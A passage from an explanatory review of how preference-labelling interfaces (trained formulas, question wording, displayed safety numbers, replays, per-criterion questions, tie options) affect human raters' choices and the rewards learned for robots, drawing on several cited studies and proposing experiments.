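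In a follow-up, ten new people per group had the same training but then judged a different game, with a spaceship, asteroid fields and new point values. They learned its rules before judging.

| | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Matched partial return, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Matched regret, same game | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Matched partial return, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Matched regret, new game | 72.9% | 72.6% |

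Training brought choices significantly closer to both formulas in the same game. In the new game, it brought choices closer to the partial return formula but had no effect for regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning two games and a difficult calculation. People trained on regret did find it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, but they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7, which doesn't suggest exhaustion. They also felt less able to calculate the number they were taught (4.6 against 6.0). Another possible reason is that training on regret had less room to help, because the control group's preferences already matched regret 73% of the time without it.

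People could follow a rule without agreeing with it. When asked how often they agreed that the higher score so far was better, people trained on partial return in the original game gave a rating of only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Their choices fitted partial return well, but partly because they were applying a rule they doubted, so such choices may not reflect what raters think.

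### When following the formula isn't enough

The learned rewards didn't always improve when people's choices did. In the original game, training people on regret helped a program built on the assumption that people choose by regret. The equivalent program for partial return still did poorly after people were trained on partial return, even though they had followed the formula.

The probable reason is that most pairs consisted of two segments of three moves each. If every move earned 10 points more, both segments would gain 30 points and the difference between them would stay the same. The choices therefore can't show whether an ordinary move loses 1 point or earns 9. But the best driving is completely different in the two games, because a van that earns points for every move should drive around forever and never make its delivery.

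Pairs in which one van finishes early can resolve this question, because the two segments then have different numbers of moves. Only 72 of the 500 pairs were like this. The researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached the destination early, and a computer supplied the correct answers. With these pairs added, programs that assumed partial return learned near-optimal driving more often from every group's data.

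The same difficulty could arise with real robots, since researchers often cut clips to equal lengths. Even if a rater knows everything about two five-second clips, their choice between them can't show how bad it is for the robot to keep moving for another five seconds.

In the new game, both kinds of training improved the learned rewards, although training on regret hadn't made people's choices match regret any more closely. This is hard to explain if rewards improve because choices fit the formula better. With ten people per group, the result could be due to chance.

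### Changing only the question

The wording of the question is the easiest thing to change. In another experiment, each group of nine people learned only the rules and then answered one of three questions. The control group was asked, "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers wrote the alternative questions themselves and voted on which were most likely to work.

They then repeated the experiment with ten people per group in a version of the game with tunnels. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of a random tunnel, which on average helps if the van is far from its destination and hurts if it is near. They wrote a new question for this version, which asked about the change in expected return.

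| Game | Question | Intended formula | Match in control group | Match with this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tunnels | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Without tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| With tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| With tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |

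Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect in the intended direction (p < 0.05), and each group had just nine people. If seven people in that group had matched partial return about 55% of the time, as the control group did, and two had matched it every time, the group's average would have been 65%. The entire effect could therefore come from two people who took the question literally, or from chance differences between people.

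Asking about decision-making had no measurable effect in either game. The control group, who were asked "Which path do you prefer?", may already have been thinking about decisions, since their choices fitted regret better than partial return.

The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" unintentionally brought choices significantly closer to regret, but not significantly closer to the change in expected return. It differs from the control question by only three words. The researchers made several comparisons, so this result could be a fluke. If it is real, it shows that the effect of a small change in wording is hard to predict, even for people who have thought carefully about the formulas.

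The effects on the learned rewards were more favourable than those on the choices. In the game without tunnels, both new questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question. With tunnels, the question about starting helped, but the question about decision-making helped only with larger training sets. With smaller ones, it made no difference or made results worse.

These comparisons of learned rewards rely on reading curves by eye, without significance tests, and the rewards were learned from the choices of nine or ten people per group. The results are a reasonable basis for piloting several wordings before a large study, but not for preferring any of these wordings for robots.

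### From a grid game to robot clips

The participants in all these experiments had learned exactly how many points everything was worth, and their task was to apply someone else's values. To check that participants understood those values, the researchers excluded anyone who did badly in a quiz about the rules or who preferred a segment that ended in hitting a sheep to one that didn't. This removed 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment without tunnels. The researchers don't know how many people it removed from the experiment with displayed numbers, because they lost that part of the data.

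Showing raters a time to collision might influence their choices less than the score did in the game. The score was the total of everything that mattered, whereas a time to collision describes one property. A person watching a delivery robot may also care about speed, politeness, noise or whether the robot looks lost, and they have to weigh these against the time to collision without being told how much each counts.

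Showing raters a time to collision might influence them more than the numbers in the delivery game did. The game's map showed every coin, sheep and brick, so the numbers mostly saved people some arithmetic or planning. The game has no speeds, braking or narrowly avoided collisions. A time to collision would often give raters information that they couldn't see in the clip.

Robot researchers also have a practical advantage, because they can display a time to collision using only recorded positions and speeds, without knowing the true reward function.

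Raters still have to understand what the numbers mean. *FARPLS* (2024), which describes a system to help people label robot trajectories, points to a mismatch between the broad criteria ordinary users care about and the technical measures specialists use. One participant ignored the arm and its tilting angle, and cared more about whether the object was safe and the robot finished in an acceptable time. Similarly, "1.5 seconds" might mean little to someone who doesn't know whether the robot can stop in that time.

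The experiments make it plausible that a number beside a clip would affect choices even without an instruction to use it. They don't allow a prediction of how large the effect would be, or whether the choices would become better. (Whether such a number informs people or tells them what to value is a separate question.)

### A score that people often disregarded

Raters who see a number for each trajectory don't always choose according to it. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare animations of a simulated robot arm learning to open a window. The animations appeared side by side with their total rewards above them, and the volunteers chose one by pressing the left or right arrow key.

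The researchers report that in comparisons like their example, most volunteers preferred the animation with the lower total. They explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

The formula for the score helps explain this. It rewards the arm for having its hand close to the window handle and the handle close to the open position, but not for moving smoothly or taking a direct path. Volunteers who cared about those qualities had good reason to disagree with the score, whereas the score in the delivery game included everything people had learned to care about.

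The instructions also differed. Cao and colleagues offered the total as a reference for when a volunteer couldn't decide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed their numbers without comment to people who had just spent time learning what the numbers meant.

The contrast between the two studies is informative, but it is weak evidence. Cao and colleagues don't report how often people chose the lower total, and "comparisons of this kind" may be a small and unusual part of the 400 choices they collected for each training run. They also had no group that judged the animations without the totals. The totals could have strongly influenced close calls and had no effect on the pair in the example.

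Choosing the lower total was a mistake by the task's own score, though it isn't obvious that it was a mistake overall. Such mistakes can make training much less successful. In a separate test with a simulated button-pressing task, the researchers reversed some of the answers from a computer that always preferred the higher total. Robots trained with their method and a simple hand-written starting reward succeeded 99% of the time when 10% of the answers were reversed, but only 46% of the time when 15% were reversed.

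If people do want less clumsy movements, the score is incomplete and the volunteers were right to disregard it. Cao and colleagues take this view, and say the gap between scores and human judgement is the reason for asking people at all. This may not hold for a safety measure. A rater who disregards a short time to collision because the robot looks graceful might not have understood the danger.

### Travel times and broken rules

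An earlier study of robot navigation used a display closer to what a robotics company might want. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to draw traffic rules on a map of an industrial site where robots carry materials. The rules could be roads, zones for robots to avoid or zones with a speed limit, and people set 21 on average.

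A program then offered each person up to 20 choices between two routes for the same delivery. The map showed both routes, and a menu listed each route's duration and the rules it would break. Selecting a route highlighted the zones where it broke them. One route was the best so far, starting with one that followed the rules as far as possible. The other was an alternative that might break some of them.

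The program assumed that people add up the travel time and a penalty, in seconds, for each broken rule. Suppose the current route takes 60 seconds and breaks no rules, while the alternative takes 45 seconds but crosses a zone the user wanted robots to avoid. The penalty for crossing that zone is at most 15 seconds if the user accepts the alternative, and at least 15 if the user refuses. After several such choices, the program has a range for each penalty and can plan new routes.

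People accepted the alternative in 44% of the choices, and all but one person accepted at least one. Deliveries took 1.81 times as long under people's original rules as they would have with no rules, and 1.55 times as long after the choices. People who had drawn more rules tended to accept alternatives for a larger share of their deliveries.

Wilde and colleagues conclude that people didn't realise how much their rules would slow the robots down. That is plausible, and almost half the participants wanted to change their rules while making their choices. But everyone saw the durations and the lists, so we don't know how many would have accepted the same routes after seeing only two lines on a map. The program also favoured deliveries where the alternative saved a lot of time, which would have made acceptance more likely with any display.

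The display suited the program, which was built on the assumption that people weigh exactly the two things shown in the menu. Even so, 4 of the 31 people each made choices that contradicted one another under this assumption, so no set of penalties could explain all of that person's choices. Others may have made mistakes that didn't produce a contradiction. The program treated every choice as certain, so one careless click could permanently rule out the right penalty.

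This is the closest any of these studies came to showing people a measure of speed, because the list included any speed-limit zone the robot drove through too fast. But the list didn't give the robot's speed or how close it might come to anyone. The routes were lines on a map rather than clips, and the researchers had told participants that the robot could avoid obstacles by itself.

The menu also gave the time saved in seconds, but named the broken rules without estimating the possible consequences. Someone deciding whether a robot should cut through an area with many pedestrians could see how much sooner it would arrive, but not how many people it was likely to meet on the way. A version of the study that gave half the participants such an estimate would show whether people still accepted as many shortcuts.

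## Does a displayed number inform raters or tell them what to value?

Showing raters how close each robot came to a person could change which robot they choose for two reasons. They may already care about distance but be unable to judge it from the clip, so the number gives them information they lacked. Or they may care little about distance until they see the number, and take its display as a hint that the researchers consider distance important.

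Raters' choices alone can't show whether a displayed number informed them or changed what they valued. In the invented corridor example, a rater who misses the close pass in clip A chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a rater who sees it but doesn't mind. If the clip is then captioned "closest distance: 0.4 m", the first rater may take 3 points off A's score because they dislike close passes, and the second because the caption makes them think closeness should count. Either way, the rater now chooses A 27% of the time.

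If a displayed number hints at what to value rather than informing raters, a robot trained on their ratings learns what the researchers chose to display instead of what raters want. In that case, the researchers could have saved money by writing the penalty themselves.

A number can also inform raters and tell them what to value at the same time. Someone who has never thought about robots may take a displayed time to collision as expert advice that short times are dangerous. The advice is sound, but the rater got it from the researchers' choice to display that number, not from the number itself.

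### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

Evaluability is how easily people can tell whether a value is good or bad without something to compare it with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Students who saw only the intact one offered more than students who saw only the torn one, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.1). Without a comparison, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but they can easily tell that a torn cover is bad.

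A time to collision of 1.5 seconds, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is hard to judge on its own. A rater who scores clips one at a time may well ignore it and go by something easier to judge, such as whether the robot wobbles. In a preference comparison, the rater sees 1.5 seconds next to 2.0 and can at least tell which is longer.

The rater still doesn't know whether half a second matters. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced CD players. One had a distortion of 0.003% and held 5 discs, while the other had a distortion of 0.01% and held 20. Students who saw only one player offered more if it held 20 discs. Other students also read that distortion ranges from 0.002% to 0.012% on the market, and they offered more for the low-distortion player whether they saw one or both.

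The range seems to have informed the students, because those who saw both players leaned towards low distortion even without it (p = 0.06). But Hsee gave a range only for distortion, which could also have led students to think distortion was important.

A range for time to collision would have the same problem, and researchers would also have to choose the range. A value of 1.5 seconds looks good in a set of clips that runs from 0.5 to 2 seconds, but poor in one that runs from 1 to 10 seconds. The time the robot needs to stop is a better reference because it doesn't depend on which other clips are in the set.

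Showing two options together doesn't always improve judgement, though it clearly did in a later dinnerware experiment by Hsee (1998). People who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but people who saw both valued the larger set more. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that such reversals don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable. A pedestrian usually meets one robot at a time, so a half-second difference that stands out on a screen may not affect how comfortable the pedestrian feels, though it can still affect whether the robot stops in time. Side-by-side numbers therefore seem more suitable for judging measured safety than perceived safety.

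### The same fact in another unit

The clearest evidence that a change of unit can inform people comes from fuel economy. Over 10,000 miles, going from 12 to 14 miles per gallon saves about 119 gallons, while going from 28 to 40 saves about 107. Most people judge by the difference in miles per gallon, so they wrongly think the second change saves more fuel.

In one experiment, 171 people had to decide which half of a town's fleet to replace with hybrids. They could raise 100 vehicles from 15 to 19 miles per gallon, or another 100 from 34 to 44. The first option saves about twice as much fuel, even though its gain in miles per gallon is smaller. Only 25% of people chose it when they saw only miles per gallon, compared with 64% when they also saw gallons per 100 miles. The instructions had already made saving fuel the overriding goal, so the added unit can't have worked by changing what people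 valued.

Seconds to collision can mislead in the same way as miles per gallon. For a robot driving straight at a standing person, the steady braking needed to stop in time is

braking needed = speed / (2 × time to collision)

At 1.5 metres per second, this gives:

| Change in time to collision | Seconds gained | Reduction in braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.0 to 1.5 s | 0.5 | 0.25 m/s² |
| From 6.0 to 7.0 s | 1.0 | 0.018 m/s² |

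The half second gained close to the person reduces the braking needed about 14 times as much as the full second gained further away. A rater who just subtracts the seconds would wrongly value the full-second gain more.

This doesn't mean researchers should always show the braking, because the unit on display can change what people choose. The University of Michigan's *Sticky issue with numbers fuels gas mileage confusion* describes experiments in which more than 2,100 consumers chose between SUVs. They usually picked the more efficient one when the display emphasised miles per gallon, but the less efficient one when it emphasised gallons per 100 miles. The researchers attribute this to the size of the numbers, since a gap of 7 miles per gallon becomes just over 1 gallon per 100 miles. A braking difference of 0.25 metres per second squared could look equally trivial, though raters might take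 it more seriously as 25 centimetres per second squared.

Displayed averages can also mislead people. Gamliel (2015) compared a car that gets 11 miles per gallon in the city and 24 on motorways with one that gets 14 and 19. The simple averages are 17.5 and 16.5, but over equal city and motorway distances the first car gets about 15 and the second about 16. When people saw simple averages for pairs like this, about 70% chose the less efficient car.

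Of the two robots that drive up to a standing person, robot B has the longer average time to collision (4.9 seconds against 3.0), but robot A has the longer minimum (2.0 against 1.5). Averaging the reciprocals, which corrects the error with the cars, only narrows B's lead to about 4.0 against 2.7, because B spends longer far from the person, where no collision can happen. Researchers who display the average would probably steer raters towards B, even if every rater treats the number only as information.

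### Ratings, warning bands and several numbers at once

*Translated attributes* are different ways of expressing the same fact, such as a car's fuel economy given as a yearly cost or as a greenhouse gas rating. *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* (Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments. In the first, 320 people made nine choices between a cheaper car and a more efficient one. People with stronger environmental values chose the efficient car more often, but only when the display included a greenhouse gas rating.

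The rating mainly changed the choices of people who already cared, as we would expect if it worked as information. In the third experiment, with 606 people, participants who didn't see the rating also chose according to their values if they had just answered the questionnaire about those values or watched a short explanation of how fuel cost relates to emissions. Average questionnaire scores were almost the same for people who had seen the rating (54.0 out of 75) and people who had seen only the fuel cost (53.2), so the rating doesn't seem to have created new values.

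The questionnaire covers broad attitudes, such as whether humans have the right to modify nature. Nine choices between cars would hardly change those attitudes, but a hint could still make emissions count for more in the choices. People who care about the environment may also be more willing to follow an environmental hint. Ungemach and colleagues acknowledge that displaying a rating can reveal what the designer wants people to choose, but argue that this wouldn't explain their results without further assumptions.

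*Change in Labels Could Increase Interest in Fuel Efficiency*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that a fuel-cost measure on a label made people give efficiency more weight even when the efficient car wouldn't pay for itself. That is reasonable for someone who also cares about emissions, but a mistake for someone who only wants to save money.

Words may have a stronger effect than figures. In *This way, please*, Mertens, Hahnel and Brosch (2020) had 701 people in Germany choose between washing machines in two sessions about two and a half weeks apart. In the second session, some people also saw the running costs, others the carbon emissions in kilograms, and others a rating of environmental friendliness from "insufficient" to "excellent". Only the verbal rating significantly increased choices of the efficient machine, multiplying the odds by about 17, compared with 1.6 for running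 costs and 1.7 for carbon. A group that saw no new label chose much as before.

Mertens and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't be the whole explanation, because the carbon figure should have revealed the same wish. But "insufficient" is a much clearer hint about what the researchers want than a number of kilograms. It is also much easier to understand, so the result is consistent with either a wish to please or better understanding.

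For a robot, a red "danger" band below 2 seconds would probably shift raters' choices more than the plain figure "1.5 s". The band also depends on someone's decision about where danger starts, so a robot at 1.9 seconds gets the same label as one at 0.5 but a different label from one at 2.1. Showing the seconds alongside the robot's stopping time leaves more of the judgement to the rater.

It is less clear whether raters count how many numbers favour each option. In the first car experiment, showing two measures of fuel economy increased choices of the efficient car more than showing one did. Mertens and colleagues added monthly instalments to the washing machines' prices, which gave the cheaper machine another number in its favour, and found no significant effect. If raters do count, showing more numbers could skew their choices further. Of the seven measures worked out earlier for robots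 A and B, three make B look safer, two make A look safer and two are equal. Two of B's three are mean and peak speed, which overlap considerably, so raters would be counting much of the same advantage twice.

### Pleasing the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) measured how large these effects can be, using online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money or working for pay. The researchers told some people that they expected participants to do more than they normally would, and others that they expected less. The two groups' behaviour differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers said that doing more, or less, would be a favour to them, the difference grew to about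 0.6.

If a rater's leaning towards one robot is normally distributed, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations turns an even split into 55–45, and a shift of 0.6 turns it into 73–27. In the delivery game of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the 9 or 10 percentage points that easier pairs couldn't explain correspond to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which is more than a stated expectation usually produces.

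The effect of knowing what researchers expect varies widely, though. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that told participants the hypothesis or otherwise made it explicit. On average, responses moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but the predicted effect in a new study ranges from 0.89 standard deviations towards it to 0.46 away from it. Among the 2,254 people in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), learning the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not how they behaved.

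A wish to please is therefore unlikely to explain a very large shift by itself. But people who share money or work for pay have their own reasons for what they do, so a rater with no strong view about two robots may be easier to sway. We can also learn little from these experiments about raters who use a displayed number as expert advice, because they aren't trying to please anybody.

### Preferences that form during the question

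The distinction between information and a hint depends on raters having values before they see the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. Their evidence concerns ratings of text.

In a small survey, 15 people rated how harmful it would be to answer certain requests, on a scale from 1 to 100. The requests included two pairs that differed only in wording. Rewording moved the average rating by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was significant in one of them. Only two participants (about 13%) reportedly changed any rating by 15 points or more. These figures are inconsistent, because the published spread implies an average shift of more than 25 points in one pair, which is impossible if the other 13 people moved by less than 15 points.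 The survey is therefore better treated as an illustration than as an estimate of the effect.

A larger dataset they analysed is more informative. About 90 people rated two versions of a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. For a request about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3). The wording seems to have shifted ratings in a common direction for the reactor request, while the differences for the app request look more like ordinary inconsistency.

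Preferences between robots could be equally unsettled. A rater who can't decide between two ways of crossing a corridor still has to choose one, and "2.0 s" against "1.5 s" provides a ready-made reason. Without the numbers, the rater will construct a preference from the robot's speed, its wobbles or the camera angle, so leaving the numbers out doesn't reveal a purer preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues allow that some preferences are genuine rather than constructed, and they list the signs: people give the same answer later, give it under equivalent wordings, act on it, and hold related attitudes that fit with it. Better information can bring choices closer to genuine preferences, as it seems to have done for car buyers with environmental values. So a useful way to test a displayed number is to remove it and check whether raters keep making the choices it led them to make.

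### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could extend the experiment suggested earlier for robots A and B, using a few similar pairs as well. Besides the groups who see clips alone or clips with the shortest time to collision, two more randomly assigned groups would see clips with an irrelevant number, or the times to collision without clips. Everyone would later answer questions about the unit and meet the robots in person. The two explanations predict:

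| Condition | If the number works as information | If the number works as a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Clip with time to collision | More people choose A than with clips alone | More people choose A than with clips alone |
| Clip with an irrelevant number that favours A | No change | More people choose A |
| Time to collision without a clip | Most choose A, but adding the clip changes choices when it shows something else they care about | Most choose A, and adding the clip changes little |
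| Raters who don't understand the unit | Little or no shift | About the same shift as other raters |
| Later choice after meeting both robots | People who saw only clips move towards A | People who saw the numbers move back towards B |

Raters should be able to tell whether a higher or lower value of the irrelevant number is better, but the number shouldn't affect the robot. The signal strength of the camera's wireless link is one example. Even if showing this number doesn't change raters' preferences, a time to collision could still hint at what to value, because it sounds far more relevant. Ungemach and colleagues suggest a subtler comparison, which is to vary what raters are told about the number's origin. Half could read that a designer selected it, and half that a computer drew it at random from a long list. If the number works purely as information, its origin shouldn't affect their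 preferences.

The condition without clips is the weakest test because people who care about safety above all might make the same choices with and without the clip, and so might people who simply follow the number. It would help to include some pairs in which the robot with the longer time to collision does something plainly annoying, like blocking a doorway.

To check whether raters understand the unit, researchers could borrow Hsee's question about whether people have any idea how good a value is. They should also ask a question with a right answer, such as how fast a robot is approaching if it is 3 metres away and the time to collision is 1.5 seconds (2 metres per second). Both questions should come after the choices so that they don't teach people the unit or draw attention to it. If showing the number shifts choices by 25 percentage points more among people who understand the unit, detecting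 that difference takes about 125 people in each of four groups: those who do and don't understand it, with and without the number.

De Quidt and colleagues' method would help separate the wish to please researchers from other reasons for choosing A. Researchers could tell some of the raters who see times to collision that they are expected to choose the longer time less often than they normally would. If these raters still choose A more often than raters who see only the clips, the wish to please probably isn't the whole explanation.

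For the later choice, participants would stand in a corridor while each robot drove up to them, with safeguards and no numbers or labels. They might still be unable to feel a half-second difference, in which case a return to B wouldn't show that the number had misled them. Researchers could let half the participants also watch each robot approach a foam dummy with its steering switched off. That demonstration is itself a hint about what to value, so the other half should go without it.

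The result could easily be a mixture of the two. Suppose 40% of people choose A from clips alone and 70% choose it when they also see the times to collision. If both groups settle at 60% after meeting the robots, 20 points of the 30-point increase remained, and the other 10 were present only while the number was displayed.

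## Which other changes to the interface help raters?

Besides showing raters numbers, researchers can replay important moments, ask for written reasons, split one question into several, offer a "can't tell" button, or explain what the robot can do. Some of these changes might help raters see a safety difference. Others might only make raters more likely to give the same answer when they see the same pair again. Consistency is much easier to measure than accuracy, because researchers can repeat a question without knowing the right answer.

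### What people missed in videos of a robot arm

Before building *FARPLS*, a system for comparing robot trajectories, its designers asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos each. In every video, a simulated arm picked up one of six cans from a table and put it in a bin. Participants then reviewed a recording of their screen and explained what they had been thinking.

In these reviews, one participant didn't notice a minor collision between the can and the table. Others pointed out that the videos couldn't show contact force. Several didn't know what was normal for this robot, so they couldn't say whether a path was long or short.

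One participant at first thought the robot must never knock the can over, because it would then be unable to pick it up. Later he saw a robot push a can over and still grab it, and he changed how much collisions mattered to him. His early and late answers therefore followed different standards, and the change depended on which videos he happened to see. The later standard wasn't obviously better, because knocking something over may still matter even if the robot recovers.

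### Replays, charts and reminders

*FARPLS* adds buttons below the videos for moments such as each collision, the can's highest point and its closest approach to the table's edge. Pointing at a button shows a still image of the moment, and clicking it replays that part of the video in a loop. This could help raters notice a brief collision they would otherwise miss. But the buttons don't distinguish light collisions from hard ones, and one participant in the later test asked for a measure of how severe each collision was.

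The system also measures eleven properties of each trajectory, including speed, contact force and smoothness, and works out how unusual each value is:

z = (value − average for all trajectories) / standard deviation

For each trajectory, a chart shows the property that is furthest from average in either direction, measured in standard deviations. If an arm's speed is 2.5 standard deviations above average and its contact force is 2 above, the chart shows the speed. The rater learns what is unusual about the trajectory, which may not be what is dangerous. If most robots in a set of clips pass too close to people, passing too close isn't unusual, so the chart may not show it.

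Raters start with pairs that cover a wide range of behaviour, so they learn early what the robot can do. Later, the program takes into account how similar the two trajectories are and how much other raters disagreed about them. It repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 pairs, and then after every 10. If raters give the same answer again, a message praises their care. If they change their answer, it suggests a break.

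### What improved in the test

The designers tested the system with 42 people, who each compared 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones. Half used the full system, and the other half saw only the two videos and a progress bar.

| | Plain interface | *FARPLS* | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes | Yes |
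| Ease of establishing criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| Support for spotting important features (1–7) | 4.10 | 5.76 | Yes |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence in own answers (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Feeling of overlooking details (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |

If we ignore ties and assume that a rater favours one trajectory with the same probability each time, 79% agreement means choosing the favourite 88% of the time, and 89% agreement means choosing it 94% of the time. People watching a robot arm in the plain interface made the same choice in 79% of pairs without switching interface. This is a rough baseline for de Heuvel's navigation study, where people made the same choice in about 69% of pairs after switching.

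The test can't show which part of the system made answers steadier. Only people using the full system received messages about their care and attention, and those messages might have kept them alert even without the charts and replays. The designers acknowledge that they would have to test the parts separately.

The 21 people with the plain interface also reported which properties they had noticed. Eighteen had neglected power use, 14 contact force, 7 speed and 2 distance. Nobody had neglected collisions, but someone who pays attention to collisions can still miss one, so we can't tell from this how many collisions people spotted. People using the full system reported noticing all eleven properties, which is unsurprising because the system had pointed them out.

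Most worryingly, both groups were about equally inclined to think they had overlooked something. Both averages were near the middle of the scale, which the designers take to mean that people didn't know whether they had missed anything. The designers also suspect overconfidence, because people with the plain interface gave less consistent answers but were not significantly less confident in them. Researchers therefore can't find the missed details by asking raters how sure they are.

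### A consistent rater can be consistently wrong

The test of *FARPLS* measured consistency, not accuracy. Its designers didn't compare the answers with any external standard, and they had too few answers to train a reward function and see how a robot would behave. The simulator recorded every contact, so they could have checked one kind of accuracy by asking raters which arm hit more objects and counting the correct answers.

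Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of clips of a delivery robot passing a person, and say which robot in each pair kept further away. The faster robot always passes closer. One rater watches from behind the robot, can't see the gap, and always picks the faster robot because it looks more assured. The other has a better view but is careless, and picks the right robot 70% of the time.

| | Same answer when asked again | Correct answers |
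|---|---|---|
| Always picks the faster robot | 100% | 0% |
| Picks the right robot 70% of the time | 58% | 70% |

Keeping only consistent raters would not remove those who are consistently wrong. Asking more people would average out careless mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a bad view of the robot, because that view misleads everyone who has it.

An interface can even produce this kind of consistency. If a chart highlighted mean speed for the earlier robots A and B, raters would have the same reason each time to choose B as safer, even though B has the shorter minimum time to collision.

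### Written reasons

When Jangir and colleagues ranked control programs for robot arms, they made raters explain every choice in writing, mainly to keep them attentive. They report in a single sentence that this "led to more accurate human annotations", but they don't define accuracy or give figures for raters who didn't have to explain their choices.

They did find that the human ranking of the six programs exactly matched a ranking based on scores from a vision-language model, which had access to the recorded positions of objects. An exact match would be very unlikely by chance, since six programs can be ranked in 720 ways. But they don't compare the human ranking with one by people who gave no reasons. The model was also told to score progress on the task, deducting points for severe damage and ignoring minor disturbances. Agreement with its scores therefore wouldn't show that raters had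 noticed a light collision or a near miss.

Requiring raters to write a reason probably discourages careless clicking and may lead some to watch a clip again. It can't help them see a gap that the camera hides. It could also lead them to give more weight to differences that are easy to put into words, such as "it dropped the cup", than to a vague sense that the robot came in too fast.

Asking raters for their reasons may help the researchers more than the raters. In the invented corridor example, people chose the close pass 88% of the time, either because they hadn't noticed it or because they thought the question was about delivery time. Researchers could tell these two groups apart from reasons like "neither robot went near her" and "this one got there first".

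### Separate questions for each criterion

A rater who has to give one overall answer must decide how to trade off speed against safety. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* avoids this by asking raters to compare two videos separately on criteria such as speed, smoothness and damage. Raters can also call the two equal on a criterion. One network then learns to score a trajectory on whichever criterion it is given.

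Raters could answer several questions after watching a pair once, which cut the time per answer by a factor of about 1.85, but each pair must have taken longer. In a task where a robot puts toast on a plate, raters gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, or about five per pair. If the average saving applied to that task, each pair took 5 / 1.85, or about 2.7 times as long as it would have with a single question.

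The researchers trained real robot arms on both kinds of answers. They collected as many overall answers as separate ones, or as many as they could afford, and ran 20 trials per method on each task:

| Task | Success with one overall question | Success with separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 77% | 94% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the chosen bowl | 19% | 81% |

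An overall question can be hard to answer. In the toast task, for example, one robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Separate questions let the rater report both faults without deciding which is worse.

However, the improvement doesn't show that raters noticed more. The robots trained on separate answers also received a target score for each criterion, so the researchers could tell them which bowl to use, which a single overall score can't convey. The gain on the other three tasks is still sizeable, but the researchers measured how well the robots performed, not whether the raters' answers were correct.

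A separate question about safety could help by directing raters' attention. Someone who has to say which robot kept further from the person will probably look at the gap, even if they would otherwise have judged by speed. If the gap isn't visible, they can only guess or answer "equal". The training program drops "equal" answers, so they at least don't teach the robot anything false.

Who chooses the criteria also matters. In the toast task, raters wrote their own and came up with 41 different labels. But raters might not think of braking if a robot leaves too little room to stop and never hits anybody. Researchers can add a question about braking themselves, though doing so hints that braking is important.

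Another option is to fix the order in which raters consider the criteria. For *HumanTracker* (2026), a benchmark for robots that copy human movement, six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics first checked whether either robot had failed to finish or lost its balance. They went on to compare jitter, then sliding feet, and finally how natural the whole movement looked only if neither had. This order prevents a robot that falls from winning because it moved gracefully. A similar order for delivery robots could put collisions and near misses ahead of speed, but raters would still have to recognise a near miss.

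### Ties, rankings and "can't tell"

The controls raters use also affect their answers. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of giving an opinion: a slider for one option, a choice between two, sliders for several options, and three kinds of ranking. One ranking allowed no ties, one allowed ties, and one let people place each option on a level from "terrible" to "excellent". All six let people answer "I don't know".

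Each of the 360 participants used one interface, either to improve a computer's summaries of news articles or to adjust the colours of photographs. After each round, the program used their answers to suggest new versions. People with a single slider needed more rounds than people who chose between two options. In the summary task, people who couldn't record a tie ticked "I don't know" more often than those who could, so some may have ticked it to mean that two summaries were about equally good.

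Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with levels, but favour a choice between two options when fast decisions matter most. The levels encouraged people to record more ties. The researchers also report that this format led to the best results, as measured by the program's estimate of what people wanted, but their table for the summary task shows no significant advantage over the other two rankings (p = 0.78 and 0.39).

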